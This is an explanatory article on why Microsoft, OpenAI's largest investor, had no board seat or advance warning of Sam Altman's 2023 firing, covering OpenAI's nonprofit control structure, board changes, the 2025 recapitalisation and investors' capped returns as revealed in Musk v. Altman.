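# Why Microsoft had no OpenAI board seat and no advance warning of Sam Altman's firing in 2023

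## OpenAI, Microsoft and the firing of November 2023

OpenAI is the American artificial intelligence company that makes ChatGPT. On Friday 17 November 2023, the directors of OpenAI, Inc., the nonprofit that then controlled the whole organisation, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and had committed about $13 billion, but it had no seat on the nonprofit's board and no vote on the firing. Its executives learned of the decision only minutes beforehand.

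Microsoft had a good deal at stake in OpenAI. Albergotti (2023), in *OpenAI has received just a fraction of Microsoft’s $10 billion investment*, noted that Microsoft had built OpenAI's technology into Windows, Office and the programming service GitHub, so trouble at OpenAI could affect the earnings of a $2.75 trillion company. Microsoft's shares fell more than 3% in after-hours trading that Friday, according to GeekWire, a technology news site in Seattle. GeekWire later reported from the courtroom that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that the company had been "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI". An investor that exposed would normally have had a representative at board meetings.

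Altman was out for five days. The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, as its chairman. Brockman resigned within hours. On Sunday, after weekend talks about bringing Altman back, the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, and Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and key members of the team. Confino (2023) reported in *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* that by Monday evening more than 700 of roughly 750 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board that kept only one of the directors who had dismissed him, Adam D'Angelo.

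### A nonprofit with a company beneath it

Altman, Brockman, the researcher Ilya Sutskever, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and several others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its stated purpose was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work, benefits all of humanity. A nonprofit of this kind has no shareholders or other owners, nobody may draw a profit from it, and its directors must use its assets for its purpose.

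Microsoft was not among OpenAI's first backers. "Did we get called to participate?" Nadella asked colleagues on the day of the launch, having seen Amazon's cloud business among the donors. GeekWire found that message among more than 200 documents, most of them court filings, which also record how slowly Microsoft warmed to OpenAI. Microsoft began as a supplier. In August 2016 Altman told Musk of a deal for $50 million of computing over three years, which Altman called a donation. A year later OpenAI asked for far more computing, about 10,000 servers, to train a system that could beat the best players of the video game Dota 2. A Microsoft executive told Nadella that the cost made the request a "non-starter". In early 2018 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI treated the company as "a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", the chips used to train AI models.

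OpenAI and Microsoft both changed course in 2019. OpenAI's leaders had concluded that they needed much more capital, so they set up a for-profit partnership, OpenAI LP, beneath the nonprofit to raise it. From the end of 2022, its successor, OpenAI Global, LLC, took investors' money. Investors could earn a return up to an agreed limit, but the terms warned them to consider treating their investment as a donation. At Microsoft, Scott had looked into Google's progress in training large models and "got very, very worried". Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, wanted the company to build its own AI, but Nadella and Scott decided that OpenAI's work on large language models was the better bet.

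Microsoft invested in OpenAI's for-profit company. The power to dismiss the chief executive belonged to the board of the nonprofit that controlled it, in which no investor could buy shares. When it announced Altman's removal, OpenAI (2023) described the nonprofit as "the overall governing body for all OpenAI activities".

### What Microsoft had promised and what it had paid

Microsoft committed money to OpenAI in three rounds. In July 2019 it agreed to invest $1 billion, with an option on a second billion, and became what OpenAI (2019) called its "exclusive cloud provider". This meant OpenAI would rent its computing from Azure, Microsoft's network of data centres. In March 2021 Microsoft committed up to $2 billion more, which neither company disclosed for almost two years. In January 2023, two months after the launch of ChatGPT, it committed a further $10 billion.

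In January 2023, Microsoft (2023) announced only a "multiyear, multibillion dollar investment". OpenAI (2023) gave no figure in its parallel notice either, though it repeated that the nonprofit governed the company. Microsoft first confirmed the $13 billion total in its accounts for the quarter that ended in September 2024, according to GeekWire, so the figure circulating during the crisis came from press reports.

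Not all of the $13 billion that Microsoft committed to OpenAI was cash. Part of it came as cloud credits, which entitle the holder to use a provider's servers up to a stated value. The size of that part is harder to establish, and accounts differ even on the first billion. Brockman wrote on an online forum in 2019 that it was a "cash investment", while Altman told the *New York Times* that most of it would go on computing; SiliconANGLE (2019) reported both remarks. The Information, working from internal data, later reported that the deal included a large quantity of Azure credits, so OpenAI had brought in barely any revenue as an Azure customer. Although OpenAI could in principle have spent cash anywhere, the disagreement matters less because it had agreed to buy its computing from Microsoft. Fortune (2019) noted that some of the money might therefore return to Microsoft as cloud purchases.

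The other gap is between promising money and paying it, since large investors often pay in instalments, or tranches. The day after the firing, Albergotti reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the agreement, that Microsoft had wired only a fraction of the $10 billion and that a significant portion of the funding consisted of computing. Both companies declined to comment. Microsoft's accounts make the report more plausible. Its annual report for the year to 30 June 2026 lists total commitments of $13.0 billion, of which $11.9 billion had been funded, leaving $1.1 billion unpaid more than two and a half years after the firing. The accounts don't give the balance for November 2023, but articles from that week that said Microsoft had "invested $13 billion" almost certainly overstated what it had handed over, and Microsoft could still withhold whatever it had not yet paid.

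### What boards do, and why investors want a seat

A board of directors oversees a corporation but does not run it from day to day. It appoints the chief executive, approves the largest decisions, monitors results and can dismiss the chief executive if it loses confidence. Directors decide by majority vote, and each owes a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act for the benefit of someone else or a stated purpose. In an ordinary company, directors owe this duty to the company and its shareholders.

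Shareholders in an ordinary company choose the directors, usually with one vote for each share, and can vote them out, so the board that oversees the chief executive answers to the investors. If the directors dismiss a chief executive whom the holder of 60% of the shares wants to keep, that shareholder can replace them, and the new directors can reinstate the chief executive. This may take some weeks, depending on the company's rules, but the outcome is not much in doubt, and directors who know this will generally consult a large shareholder first. OpenAI's investors, however, could not vote out the nonprofit's directors, as Confino reported.

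Investors in start-ups seldom rely on shareholder votes alone. Their shares do not trade on an exchange, so they cannot easily sell if they dislike the management, and the founders may hold enough votes to outvote everyone else. The investor who leads a funding round therefore tends to negotiate a contractual right to name a director, and often makes the money conditional on getting it. Karen Brenner, who directs law and business initiatives at New York University's Stern School of Business, told Confino that it was unusual for a venture that needed so much capital to give its investors no degree of "voice or control or oversight".

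A board seat would have given Microsoft only one vote. OpenAI's board had six members before the firing. Four of them, Sutskever, D'Angelo, technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Georgetown University researcher Helen Toner, removed the other two, Altman and Brockman. If a seventh director from Microsoft had voted against the dismissal, the four would still have had a majority. Microsoft's director would have changed the result only by also persuading one of the four, or by holding one of their seats.

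The information an investor gets from a board seat is often worth more than the vote. Directors see budgets and plans before outsiders do and can question management. OpenAI's directors got less of this benefit than usual. Toner and McCauley testified that they had no advance notice of ChatGPT's launch and learned of it from screenshots on social media, and Toner described herself as "used to the board not being very informed".

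Directors are also normally entitled to notice of board meetings, which is the right most relevant to Microsoft's lack of warning. But a majority can talk privately first and then call a meeting at short notice. A director nominated by an investor still owes a fiduciary duty to the organisation and is not simply free to pass on confidential board discussions. A Microsoft representative on the nonprofit board would have owed that duty to OpenAI's mission, and might have had to hear the board discuss Altman's future without telling Nadella. Even so, it would have been much harder to keep Microsoft from finding out until the last few minutes.

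GeekWire reported on the weekend of the firing that Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board because it had invested in the for-profit company, which had no board of its own. The closest thing Microsoft had to a link was LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, who served on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI until he left OpenAI's in March 2023.

This explanation does not fit well with what Brockman told Fortune by email in July 2019, that Microsoft was entitled to a seat on the nonprofit's board and had not yet exercised the right. If that was accurate, Microsoft's lack of a seat was at first partly its own choice, and Nadella did say publicly during the crisis that the company did not want one. However, a magazine's paraphrase of an email is weak evidence of a contractual right, and any right that existed in 2019 may not have survived the new deals of 2021 and 2023.

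### The lawsuit and its record

Much of the detail about Microsoft's part comes from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit begun in 2024. Musk accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of abandoning the charity he had helped fund, and accused Microsoft of helping them do it. The case made public emails, text messages and internal memos that the participants wrote at the time, and Nadella, Altman and several former directors testified under oath. The exhibits and testimony are therefore the best evidence now available, although Musk's side selected many of the exhibits.

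Musk had given OpenAI an estimated $38 million to $44 million and left its board in 2018. By the time of the suit he owned a competitor, xAI. In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers sent the case to trial. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, she rejected the claim that Microsoft had unjustly enriched itself at Musk's expense, but let a jury decide whether Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach its duties to donors. The trial in Oakland, California, lasted three weeks and included hundreds of pieces of evidence, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). On 18 May 2026 the jury decided that Musk had sued too late, Fortune (2026) reported, so the trial produced no finding on the merits. Musk said he would appeal.

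The record is slanted toward Musk's case. GeekWire described the exhibits that became public in January 2026 as "a partial record selected to support his claims". Musk's lawyers had good reason to pick messages that made Microsoft look powerful and OpenAI look compliant, and no reason to include dull exchanges in which Microsoft asked for something and did not get it. The public copies also had names and figures blacked out, some of which emerged only at trial. A timestamped text message is good evidence of what Nadella wrote to Altman on a given morning, but much weaker evidence of how typical that exchange was or of what the two men then said by phone.

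The testimony has the opposite weakness, because Nadella gave it in May 2026, two and a half years after the events, as the head of a company that Musk was suing. Courthouse News reported that Nadella described OpenAI during those days as "amateur city" and complained that directors would not give clear answers about their reasons. His account is useful as Microsoft's view of the crisis, but the company had an interest in appearing to be a bystander to other people's mistakes. The depositions of Toner and McCauley, taken for the same case, give some of the directors' side.

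## Who could choose and remove OpenAI's directors

Microsoft's money entered OpenAI at the bottom of a chain of legal entities, and the power to dismiss Altman lay at the top. These were the main entities in November 2023:

| Entity | Who owned it | Who chose the people in charge |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Inc., the nonprofit | Nobody | Its own directors |
| OpenAI GP, L.L.C., the managing entity | The nonprofit | The nonprofit board |
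| The holding company | The nonprofit, employees and investors other than Microsoft | The nonprofit board |
| OpenAI Global, LLC, the for-profit company | The holding company, with Microsoft as a minority owner | The nonprofit board, through OpenAI GP |

Ben Parr described this arrangement in The Information soon after the firing. The holding company owned most of the for-profit company but did not run it. The nonprofit controlled the for-profit company through a separate entity, which TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* identifies as OpenAI GP. GP stands for general partner, the partner that manages a partnership while the limited partners supply money and share the returns.

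The owners of a limited liability company sign an operating agreement, a contract that sets out who runs the company. It can give one party every management decision, regardless of who supplied the money. Microsoft had a 49% share of OpenAI's for-profit company, according to Meyer (2023) in *OpenAI's ongoing uncertainty is a gift to the company's rivals*, but even a larger share would not by itself have let Microsoft choose the manager.

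Accounts differ on which OpenAI entity Microsoft had a stake in. Fortune (2023) reviewed a map of the structure from late 2022 and listed Microsoft among the owners of the holding company, alongside employees and venture capital firms. Parr placed the stake one level lower, in the for-profit company. The dates probably explain the difference. OpenAI (2025) said in a court filing that it formed OpenAI Global on 28 December 2022, so the map may show the older arrangement. Microsoft's voting power was the same either way, because the nonprofit also had full governance rights over the holding company.

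The full structure was more complex than the table shows. *Second Amended Complaint* (Musk, 2025) lists about twenty OpenAI entities, several of them connected with a start-up investment fund. OpenAI LP, the partnership formed in 2019, became OpenAI OpCo, LLC in January 2023. Employees held interests through another entity, Aestas, LLC. Under Aestas' *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement* (2023), members could not transfer their interests without the company's consent, and the company could make them withdraw once they stopped working for OpenAI. An outsider therefore could not buy up employees' interests without the company's knowledge, and those interests carried no vote on the nonprofit's directors.

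### Why investors had no vote at the top

Shares in a subsidiary carry no vote in its parent, so an investor who wants a say in the parent ordinarily buys the parent's shares. OpenAI, Inc. had no shares to sell because its certificate of incorporation rules out capital stock. The certificate, which forms part of OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) to California's charity registry, also permanently dedicates the organisation's property to charitable purposes.

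Some nonprofits have voting members instead of shareholders, as when a professional association's members elect its board. OpenAI's certificate also ruled out members, but its January 2016 bylaws made the directors the organisation's members. This is hard to reconcile with the certificate, but the result was the same, because nobody outside the board had a vote. As members, the directors had the exclusive right to elect directors, remove them with or without cause, set the number of seats and amend the bylaws.

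Large donations carried no vote either. Musk, a large donor, could vote as a director, but under these bylaws his membership ended automatically when he left the board in 2018. State attorneys general supervise charities and can take directors to court for misusing charitable assets. That gave the public some protection, but investors could not use it to replace a director whose judgement they disliked.

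The 2016 bylaws are an imperfect guide to the rules in force in November 2023. They capped the board at seven, but OpenAI had eight directors by March 2019, so the directors had evidently changed at least that clause. The nonprofit board's control of the for-profit company is much less doubtful. OpenAI told the court in 2025 that the company had been subject to that control from the start.

The directors could still have elected someone from Microsoft. Under the 2016 bylaws, a contract between OpenAI and a company that shared one of its directors could stand if the directors without an interest in it knew the facts and approved it in good faith, or if its terms were fair to OpenAI. A Microsoft executive on the board would therefore have complicated negotiations over Azure but not made a deal impossible.

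The usual reason for keeping investors off such a board is the conflict of interest. Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofits at Tufts University, makes this point about charities that own businesses. Ebrahim (2026) wrote that investors can take a share of the profits but typically get neither a seat nor a vote for directors. This is a custom, and BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos* similarly said that the nonprofit board did not *need* to give its major investors a say. Since investors could not vote the directors out, they could only ask for a seat or make one a condition of their money.

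### The 2019 rules on directors with financial stakes

OpenAI limited investors' presence on the nonprofit's board when it created the partnership. Under the rules it announced in March 2019, only a minority of directors could hold financial stakes in the partnership at one time (OpenAI, 2019). Only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where the limited partners' interests might conflict with the mission, including decisions about payouts to investors and employees.

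The rules allowed investors on the board but limited their number and what they could vote on. Up to three directors could hold stakes on a board of eight, and up to two on a board of six. A director with a stake could vote on the appointment of an auditor, for example, but not on whether to pay investors or spend the money on research.

It is less clear how these rules would have applied to a Microsoft executive. The announcement referred to directors who hold stakes, and an executive might have had no personal interest in OpenAI while working for a company with billions of dollars in it. A sensible board would surely have treated that as a conflict, but the published wording left the question open. It is also unclear whether dismissing a chief executive counted as a decision on which investors and the mission might conflict. If it did, a Microsoft director covered by the rule would have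 had no vote on 17 November 2023.

Fortune described a stricter rule during the crisis, which barred directors from holding any financial interest in OpenAI. OpenAI may have tightened its policy after 2019, or the magazine may have simplified it. Simplification seems more likely, because the board still included employees, and OpenAI had created the partnership partly to reward employees with equity.

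### Reid Hoffman's two boards

Reid Hoffman came closest to being an exception. Microsoft bought LinkedIn, which he co-founded, in 2016, and Gulf News' *LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman stepping down from OpenAI board* noted that he was a Microsoft director when he left OpenAI's board. In March 2019 OpenAI named him as one of its eight directors and listed his charitable foundation among the partnership's investors, so the nonprofit board did include an investor, or at least someone whose foundation had invested.

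There is no good evidence that Hoffman represented Microsoft on the board. According to Malay Mail (2023), he had invested in and advised OpenAI since its founding in 2015. He was a director at least four months before Microsoft first invested in July 2019, so Microsoft cannot have obtained the seat in return for that money. When he left, no Microsoft nominee replaced him. If the seat had belonged to Microsoft, the company would presumably have filled it, or at least complained about losing it.

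Hoffman may still have been useful to Microsoft, because a person on both boards understands both organisations and can help their executives talk to each other. But his duties to OpenAI limited what he could tell Microsoft. Musk's complaint named Hoffman as a defendant and alleged a violation of section 8 of the Clayton Act, an American antitrust law that generally bars one person from serving as a director of two competing corporations. The claims that Musk took to the jury in 2026 were different.

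On 3 March 2023, Hoffman announced that he was leaving OpenAI's board. His venture capital firm, Greylock, was backing companies that paid for OpenAI's tools, such as the presentation maker Tome. In a post that NECN quoted, he worried that his seat might appear to bring "differential economic advancement", or an unfair advantage, to companies he backed. He had also co-founded Inflection AI, which was building technology similar to OpenAI's.

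Reid Hoffman may not have wanted to leave the board. Semafor's *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI’s board* (2023) cited unnamed people who said that Altman had insisted he go. Hoffman reportedly played down his role at Inflection, telling people that he had created it largely to help his co-founder, Mustafa Suleyman. Hoffman declined to comment and Altman did not respond. This is compatible with a departure over a conflict of interest, since Altman could have insisted because of a conflict that Hoffman thought manageable. Nell Minow, a corporate governance specialist, doubted that directors with ties to several AI businesses could manage such conflicts by leaving the room for particular votes. She told Fortune (2023) that "AI issues concern every aspect of operations and strategy".

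Neither explanation involves Microsoft withdrawing a representative. If Semafor's account is right, Altman removed an experienced ally of the company eight months before the board fired him.

No other investor had a seat in November 2023 either, though Microsoft had far more money at stake than the others. OpenAI listed Khosla Ventures as an investor in 2019, but the firm had nobody among the eight directors. None of the six directors at the time of the firing represented an investment firm. An OpenAI investor told Fortune that investors had not been kept informed of developments. Meyer, citing other news reports, wrote that the larger board planned after the crisis would still have no seats for Microsoft, Khosla Ventures, Sequoia Capital or Thrive Capital.

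### How the board shrank until four votes were enough

The board changed size several times. OpenAI's 2017 registration form lists three directors: Altman, Musk and Chris Clark. By March 2019 there were eight. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked for OpenAI. The other five were D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Hoffman; McCauley; Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy; and Shivon Zilis, an executive at Musk's company Neuralink. OpenAI's *Form 990* for 2020, the annual tax return of an American charity, also lists eight voting directors.

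Toner (2023) wrote when she left that she had joined the board in 2021. Karnofsky left that same year, and the board added Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman from Texas. Semafor reported that the board had nine members before Hoffman left and six a few months later. Zilis and Hurd also left in 2023, leaving the six directors listed in Fan and Nguyen's law journal article on the firing.

If every director votes, a board of eight or nine needs five votes to act, since a motion that ties four to four fails. A board of six or seven needs four. The four directors who dismissed Altman would have been one vote short at the start of 2023, but they had enough votes once two of the three departing directors had left.

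If Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd had all stayed on the board and sided with Altman and Brockman, Altman would have survived by five votes to four, but nobody knows how they would have voted. Semafor suggested that Hoffman might have had the stature to stop the dismissal, which is plausible but speculative. The same article reported that Altman had been trying to add directors in the months before the firing, so a lack of interest on his part does not explain the vacancies.

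The departures also made a dismissal harder in one respect, because all three directors who left in 2023 came from outside the company. Outside directors had held five of eight seats in 2019 and six of nine at the start of 2023, enough to outvote the staff members on the board. By November they held only three of six, so D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner needed one staff member to join them, and Sutskever did.

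Attendance could also affect the outcome. Under the 2016 bylaws, a meeting was valid only if more than half of the directors in office attended, and a majority of those present decided. Four directors could not hold a valid meeting by themselves on a board of nine, but they could on a board of six, and if only those four attended, three votes would carry the decision. Brockman was not at the meeting that dismissed Altman, as Fan and Nguyen note. The 2016 bylaws also let the directors, acting as members, remove a director without a meeting or advance notice if enough of them signed a written consent, which took four signatures on a board of six. Removing a chief executive was a decision for the board itself, which could act without a meeting only if every director agreed in writing.

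### Who chooses the directors since 2025

OpenAI completed a recapitalisation on 28 October 2025. It replaced investors' capped returns with ordinary shares in OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated public purpose as well as consider its shareholders. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the for-profit company now has its own board, separate from the foundation's.

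The Foundation appoints every director of the company and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. It does so through Class N shares, which only it holds. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation keeps this sole power for as long as it holds the shares, and must give the state 21 days' notice before agreeing to surrender it. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to issue new shares that can vote in director elections, with some exceptions for another class of shares.

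The two boards have mostly the same members. Courthouse News reported that the Foundation had eight directors at the time of the trial in May 2026, and that all but one also sat on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's safety and security committee and attends the company's board as a non-voting observer. OpenAI's undated description of its structure names eleven Foundation directors. The Foundation's agreement with California required that, within a year of the recapitalisation, a second director serve only on the Foundation's board, but OpenAI's description does not identify that director.

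This overlap may weaken the Foundation's control. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by former OpenAI employee Page Hedley and several legal advocates, argued that the power to hire and fire the company's directors would mean little if the people holding it were mainly loyal to the company. OpenAI must give directors who serve on both boards annual training on their separate duties. Training may help an honest director keep track of which role applies, but it doesn't add separate directors to the Foundation's board who could disagree with the company's.

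The rule for dismissing the chief executive has reportedly changed too. According to *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026), an account of evidence from Musk's expert witness in the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks, dismissal requires the votes of two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors, instead of a simple majority of the nonprofit board. How much stricter this is depends on who is on the board. Under the new rule, two of the three non-employee directors in November 2023 could have dismissed Altman without Sutskever. If Altman were the only employee on a board of ten, the new rule would require six votes, the same as a simple majority of all ten.

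Microsoft held roughly 27% of the company when the recapitalisation closed, slightly more than the Foundation's 26%. Microsoft's shares do not let it appoint a director, and neither OpenAI's description of the structure nor the California agreement gives Microsoft or any other investor a right to nominate one. Investors can suggest names, but the Foundation chooses the directors.

Shareholders now have one power over directors that they lacked in 2023. According to Not For Private Gain's reading of the company's charter, a two-thirds shareholder vote can remove directors, although shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If each share carries one vote, a removal that the Foundation opposed would need Microsoft's support. At the closing percentages, shareholders other than Microsoft and the Foundation held 47%, short of two-thirds.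 With Microsoft they held 74%, so Microsoft and about five-sixths of the rest could remove up to three directors from a board of ten in a year, but the Foundation alone would choose the replacements.

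## Capped returns and the warning to think of an investment as a donation

OpenAI's investors could not choose the people who ran the for-profit company, and they agreed that those people could put other things ahead of profit. The operating agreement of OpenAI Global, LLC, which was in force when the board dismissed Altman, carried a notice to investors best known for its advice to think of an investment as a donation.

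### The wording of the notice

OpenAI warned investors that they could lose the money they had put in and see no return. Many start-ups give a warning like this.

OpenAI also told investors that it would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", since it might be difficult to know what role money would play in a world with artificial general intelligence. If machines did most of the work that people now do for pay, wages, prices and ownership might all change, and nobody could say what a large sum would buy. Investors could lose their money if OpenAI failed, but even if it succeeded and owed them a fortune, that money might matter less.

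The notice also stated that OpenAI Global existed to advance the nonprofit's mission, and that its duty to that mission and to the OpenAI Charter, OpenAI's 2018 statement of principles, took precedence over any obligation to make a profit. Not For Private Gain (2025) quoted this passage in a letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Following the Charter could cost investors a great deal. OpenAI wrote in March 2019 that it was willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values to avoid a race that made safety hard to prioritise, even if investors then received little or nothing.

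According to the notice, the company might never make a profit and had no obligation to make one. It could put any or all of its cash flow back into research and related expenses. So if OpenAI had $5 billion left over after a good year, its managers could spend all of it on computing and researchers, and investors could not demand a payout merely because the money was there.

### The purple box and Microsoft's 2019 contract

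The donation sentence is older than OpenAI Global. In August 2018, Altman emailed Musk a term sheet (a summary of proposed terms) for the planned partnership, OpenAI LP. A large purple warning box at the top contained almost the same sentence, according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026).

When OpenAI announced the partnership in March 2019, it wrote that its employee and investor paperwork began with "big purple boxes". Writers sometimes confuse that notice, which concerned the partnership, with the later OpenAI Global notice, which concerned the members of the limited liability company that replaced it. In the announcement, OpenAI said that the mission came first, even if investors lost their whole stake, but it did not mention donations.

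Microsoft's July 2019 contract probably contained the donation sentence, but there is no proof. The sentence was in the term sheet eleven months earlier, Microsoft invested in the same partnership, and OpenAI said all its investor paperwork carried a purple box. But the signed contract is not public, and OpenAI did not use identical notices everywhere. The 2023 agreement of Aestas, LLC (2023), the entity connected with employees' interests, has the mission-first notice on its cover without the donation sentence. Microsoft could also have asked for different wording, though it had little reason to fight over a sentence that did it no harm.

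There is much less doubt about Microsoft's 2023 investment, which went into OpenAI Global itself. OpenAI's website said that every investor and employee was subject to the company's operating agreement.

### What the notice changed in law

The donation sentence was worded as advice ("It would be wise"), so it gave nobody a right or a duty. Its main legal use was to disclose risk. An investor who lost everything and sued, claiming that OpenAI had hidden the danger, would have had to explain why the prominent warning in the contract was not enough.

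Despite the warning to think of it as a donation, Microsoft's investment came with a claim on OpenAI's profits, which a donor would not get. For its first $1 billion, Microsoft received a convertible limited partnership interest and rights to profits of up to $20 billion, according to the January 2026 ruling in *Musk v. Altman*, published by FindLaw as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). Musk's money, by contrast, was a gift, and in March 2019 he asked Altman to state explicitly that Musk had no financial interest in OpenAI's for-profit arm.

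The mission clause disclosed a risk and also changed what the company's managers owed investors. OpenAI could do this because it formed these entities in Delaware. By default, the manager of a Delaware limited liability company owes fiduciary duties to the company and its members, much as a corporation's directors do. But the state's Limited Liability Company Act lets the operating agreement expand, restrict or eliminate those duties. The agreement cannot remove the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, a narrow rule that stops one side from exploiting gaps in the contract to deny the other what they had agreed.

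Delaware gives limited partnerships the same freedom, so OpenAI could use a similar arrangement in 2019. An ordinary corporation has much less freedom, since its shareholders cannot entirely waive their directors' duty of loyalty. The law allows partnerships and limited liability companies more on the theory that their investors can read the contract, negotiate its terms and decline to sign.

OpenAI used this freedom to direct the managers' duty towards the mission. Not For Private Gain concluded that the contract had modified the for-profit company's duties to match the nonprofit's. The 2018 term sheet stated that the fiduciary duties of the nonprofit's directors "flow exclusively to the Nonprofit, not to the Limited Partners".

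OpenAI Global's managers could have cancelled a product they thought unsafe, even if they expected it to earn $1 billion, because the mission was sufficient reason. Directors of an ordinary company could also cancel it, and courts usually defer to such decisions, but the directors would have to be able to defend the choice as good for the company and its shareholders in the long run. The mission was also sufficient reason to dismiss a chief executive, so directors who believed that removing Altman served it had no fiduciary duty to weigh Microsoft's losses against it or to ask Microsoft first.

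The duty to put the mission first did not cancel Microsoft's contractual rights. Microsoft could still sue if, for example, OpenAI withheld technology Microsoft had licensed or paid out profits in the wrong order. How far OpenAI reduced its managers' other duties is less certain, because the notice referred readers to Section 6.4 of the operating agreement for details, and OpenAI has not published that section.

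The clause also let someone other than investors hold OpenAI to its mission. Not For Private Gain argued that state attorneys general could enforce the mission throughout the organisation through their oversight of the nonprofit. These officials could take the company to court for being too commercial, but investors could not sue merely because it put its mission ahead of profit.

### How much investors could receive

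OpenAI negotiated a limit on each investor's returns in advance, and anything above it went to the nonprofit. The limit for first-round investors was 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. OpenAI expected to set lower limits in later rounds as the risk fell.

Microsoft was not among the investors with a limit of 100 times. The ruling gives its limits for each round, from which the multiples follow:

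| Agreement | Microsoft's commitment | Most it could receive | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion | 6 |
| Total | $13 billion | $92 billion | About 7.1 |

The $92 billion figure became public in May 2026, when Musk's lawyer Steven Molo questioned Nadella about a memo that Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, had sent to its board in January 2023. The figure is exactly the sum of Microsoft's three limits, so Smith was probably telling the board the most that Microsoft could receive under its contracts, not what he expected it to make. Headlines presented it as Microsoft's goal, as in Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). The word "target" came from the contract, which called the sum a "target redemption amount",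 according to *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026).

The limit would also have risen by 20% a year from 2025, according to a footnote in the memo. Molo applied the increase to the whole $92 billion, which gives about $191 billion after four increases (92 × 1.2⁴). The ruling applies it only to the $60 billion from the 2023 agreement, which would grow to about $124 billion over the same period. Adding the other $32 billion, which stays the same, gives a total of about $156 billion. The ruling is probably the better guide because it describes the terms of each investment separately, whereas Molo was making a point to a jury. Both calculations leave out the inflation adjustments that Luciano-Adams also reported.

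An annual increase in the cap makes sense because the contract let OpenAI put off paying investors indefinitely. Under a fixed cap, Microsoft might have received its $92 billion in 2045, when it would have been worth far less than in 2025. The increase also weakened the cap, since a limit that grows by 20% a year doubles in about four years.

A simplified example of how the cap divided the money treats Microsoft as the only outside investor, assumes it had paid in the full $13 billion, and ignores tax and the annual increases.

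| Money available for Microsoft's claim | Microsoft receives | The nonprofit receives |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing, so it loses $13 billion | Nothing |
| $50 billion | $50 billion | Nothing |
| $500 billion | $92 billion | $408 billion |

The cap has no effect in the first two cases, where Microsoft either bears the loss or takes everything. In the third, it sends more than four-fifths of the money to the nonprofit. After four increases in the cap, Microsoft's share of the $500 billion would be $191 billion on Molo's calculation or $156 billion on the ruling's terms, leaving less for the nonprofit.

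OpenAI had many other investors, and their claims also came ahead of most of the nonprofit's share. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified as an expert for Musk, said that under the 2023 agreement OpenAI would have to pay out $275 billion for everyone to reach their targets. The nonprofit's target was $6.08 billion, about 2.2% of the total. The nonprofit had the same multiple of 100 as the first investors, but it applied to intellectual property that the parties had valued at only $60.8 million.

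The nonprofit would receive the rest only after those targets were met. If OpenAI had paid out $500 billion, Microsoft would have received $92 billion, other investors and employees about $177 billion, and the nonprofit about $231 billion. If it had paid out $275 billion, Microsoft would still have received $92 billion and the nonprofit $6 billion. OpenAI had said in 2019 that it hoped most of the value it created would benefit everyone, but the caps could produce that result only if OpenAI became one of the most profitable companies in history.

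### Whether Microsoft treated the money as a donation

Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, wrote in an email of 14 July 2019 that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and that she was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". GeekWire found the email among the court exhibits. Hood was writing to colleagues as the deal was being settled, years before anyone sued, so the email is good evidence of how Microsoft's leadership saw the cap, though not that they expected to reach it.

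Hood also thought that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would make far more from selling computing through Azure than from any capped return. This also set Microsoft apart from a donor, because it could earn money from OpenAI even if OpenAI never distributed profits to it. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that the company had taken in nearly $9.5 billion of revenue linked to OpenAI by March 2025, according to Republic World's *'Amateur City'*. That figure is revenue before costs, which included building expensive data centres. Still, a venture capital fund that could only make money through a payout from OpenAI had more reason than Microsoft to worry about the warning to think of an investment as a donation.

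OpenAI did not treat its largest investor as a donor either. During negotiations in February 2021, Altman told Microsoft that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". He had reason to sound eager because he was trying to close a deal, but the message is hard to reconcile with the draft announcement he had sent Musk two years earlier, which stated that investors understood they should never expect a profit. Jared Birchall, who managed Musk's family office, had been sceptical from the start. After seeing the 2018 term sheet, including the purple box, he called it a "pretty plain vanilla for-profit structure".

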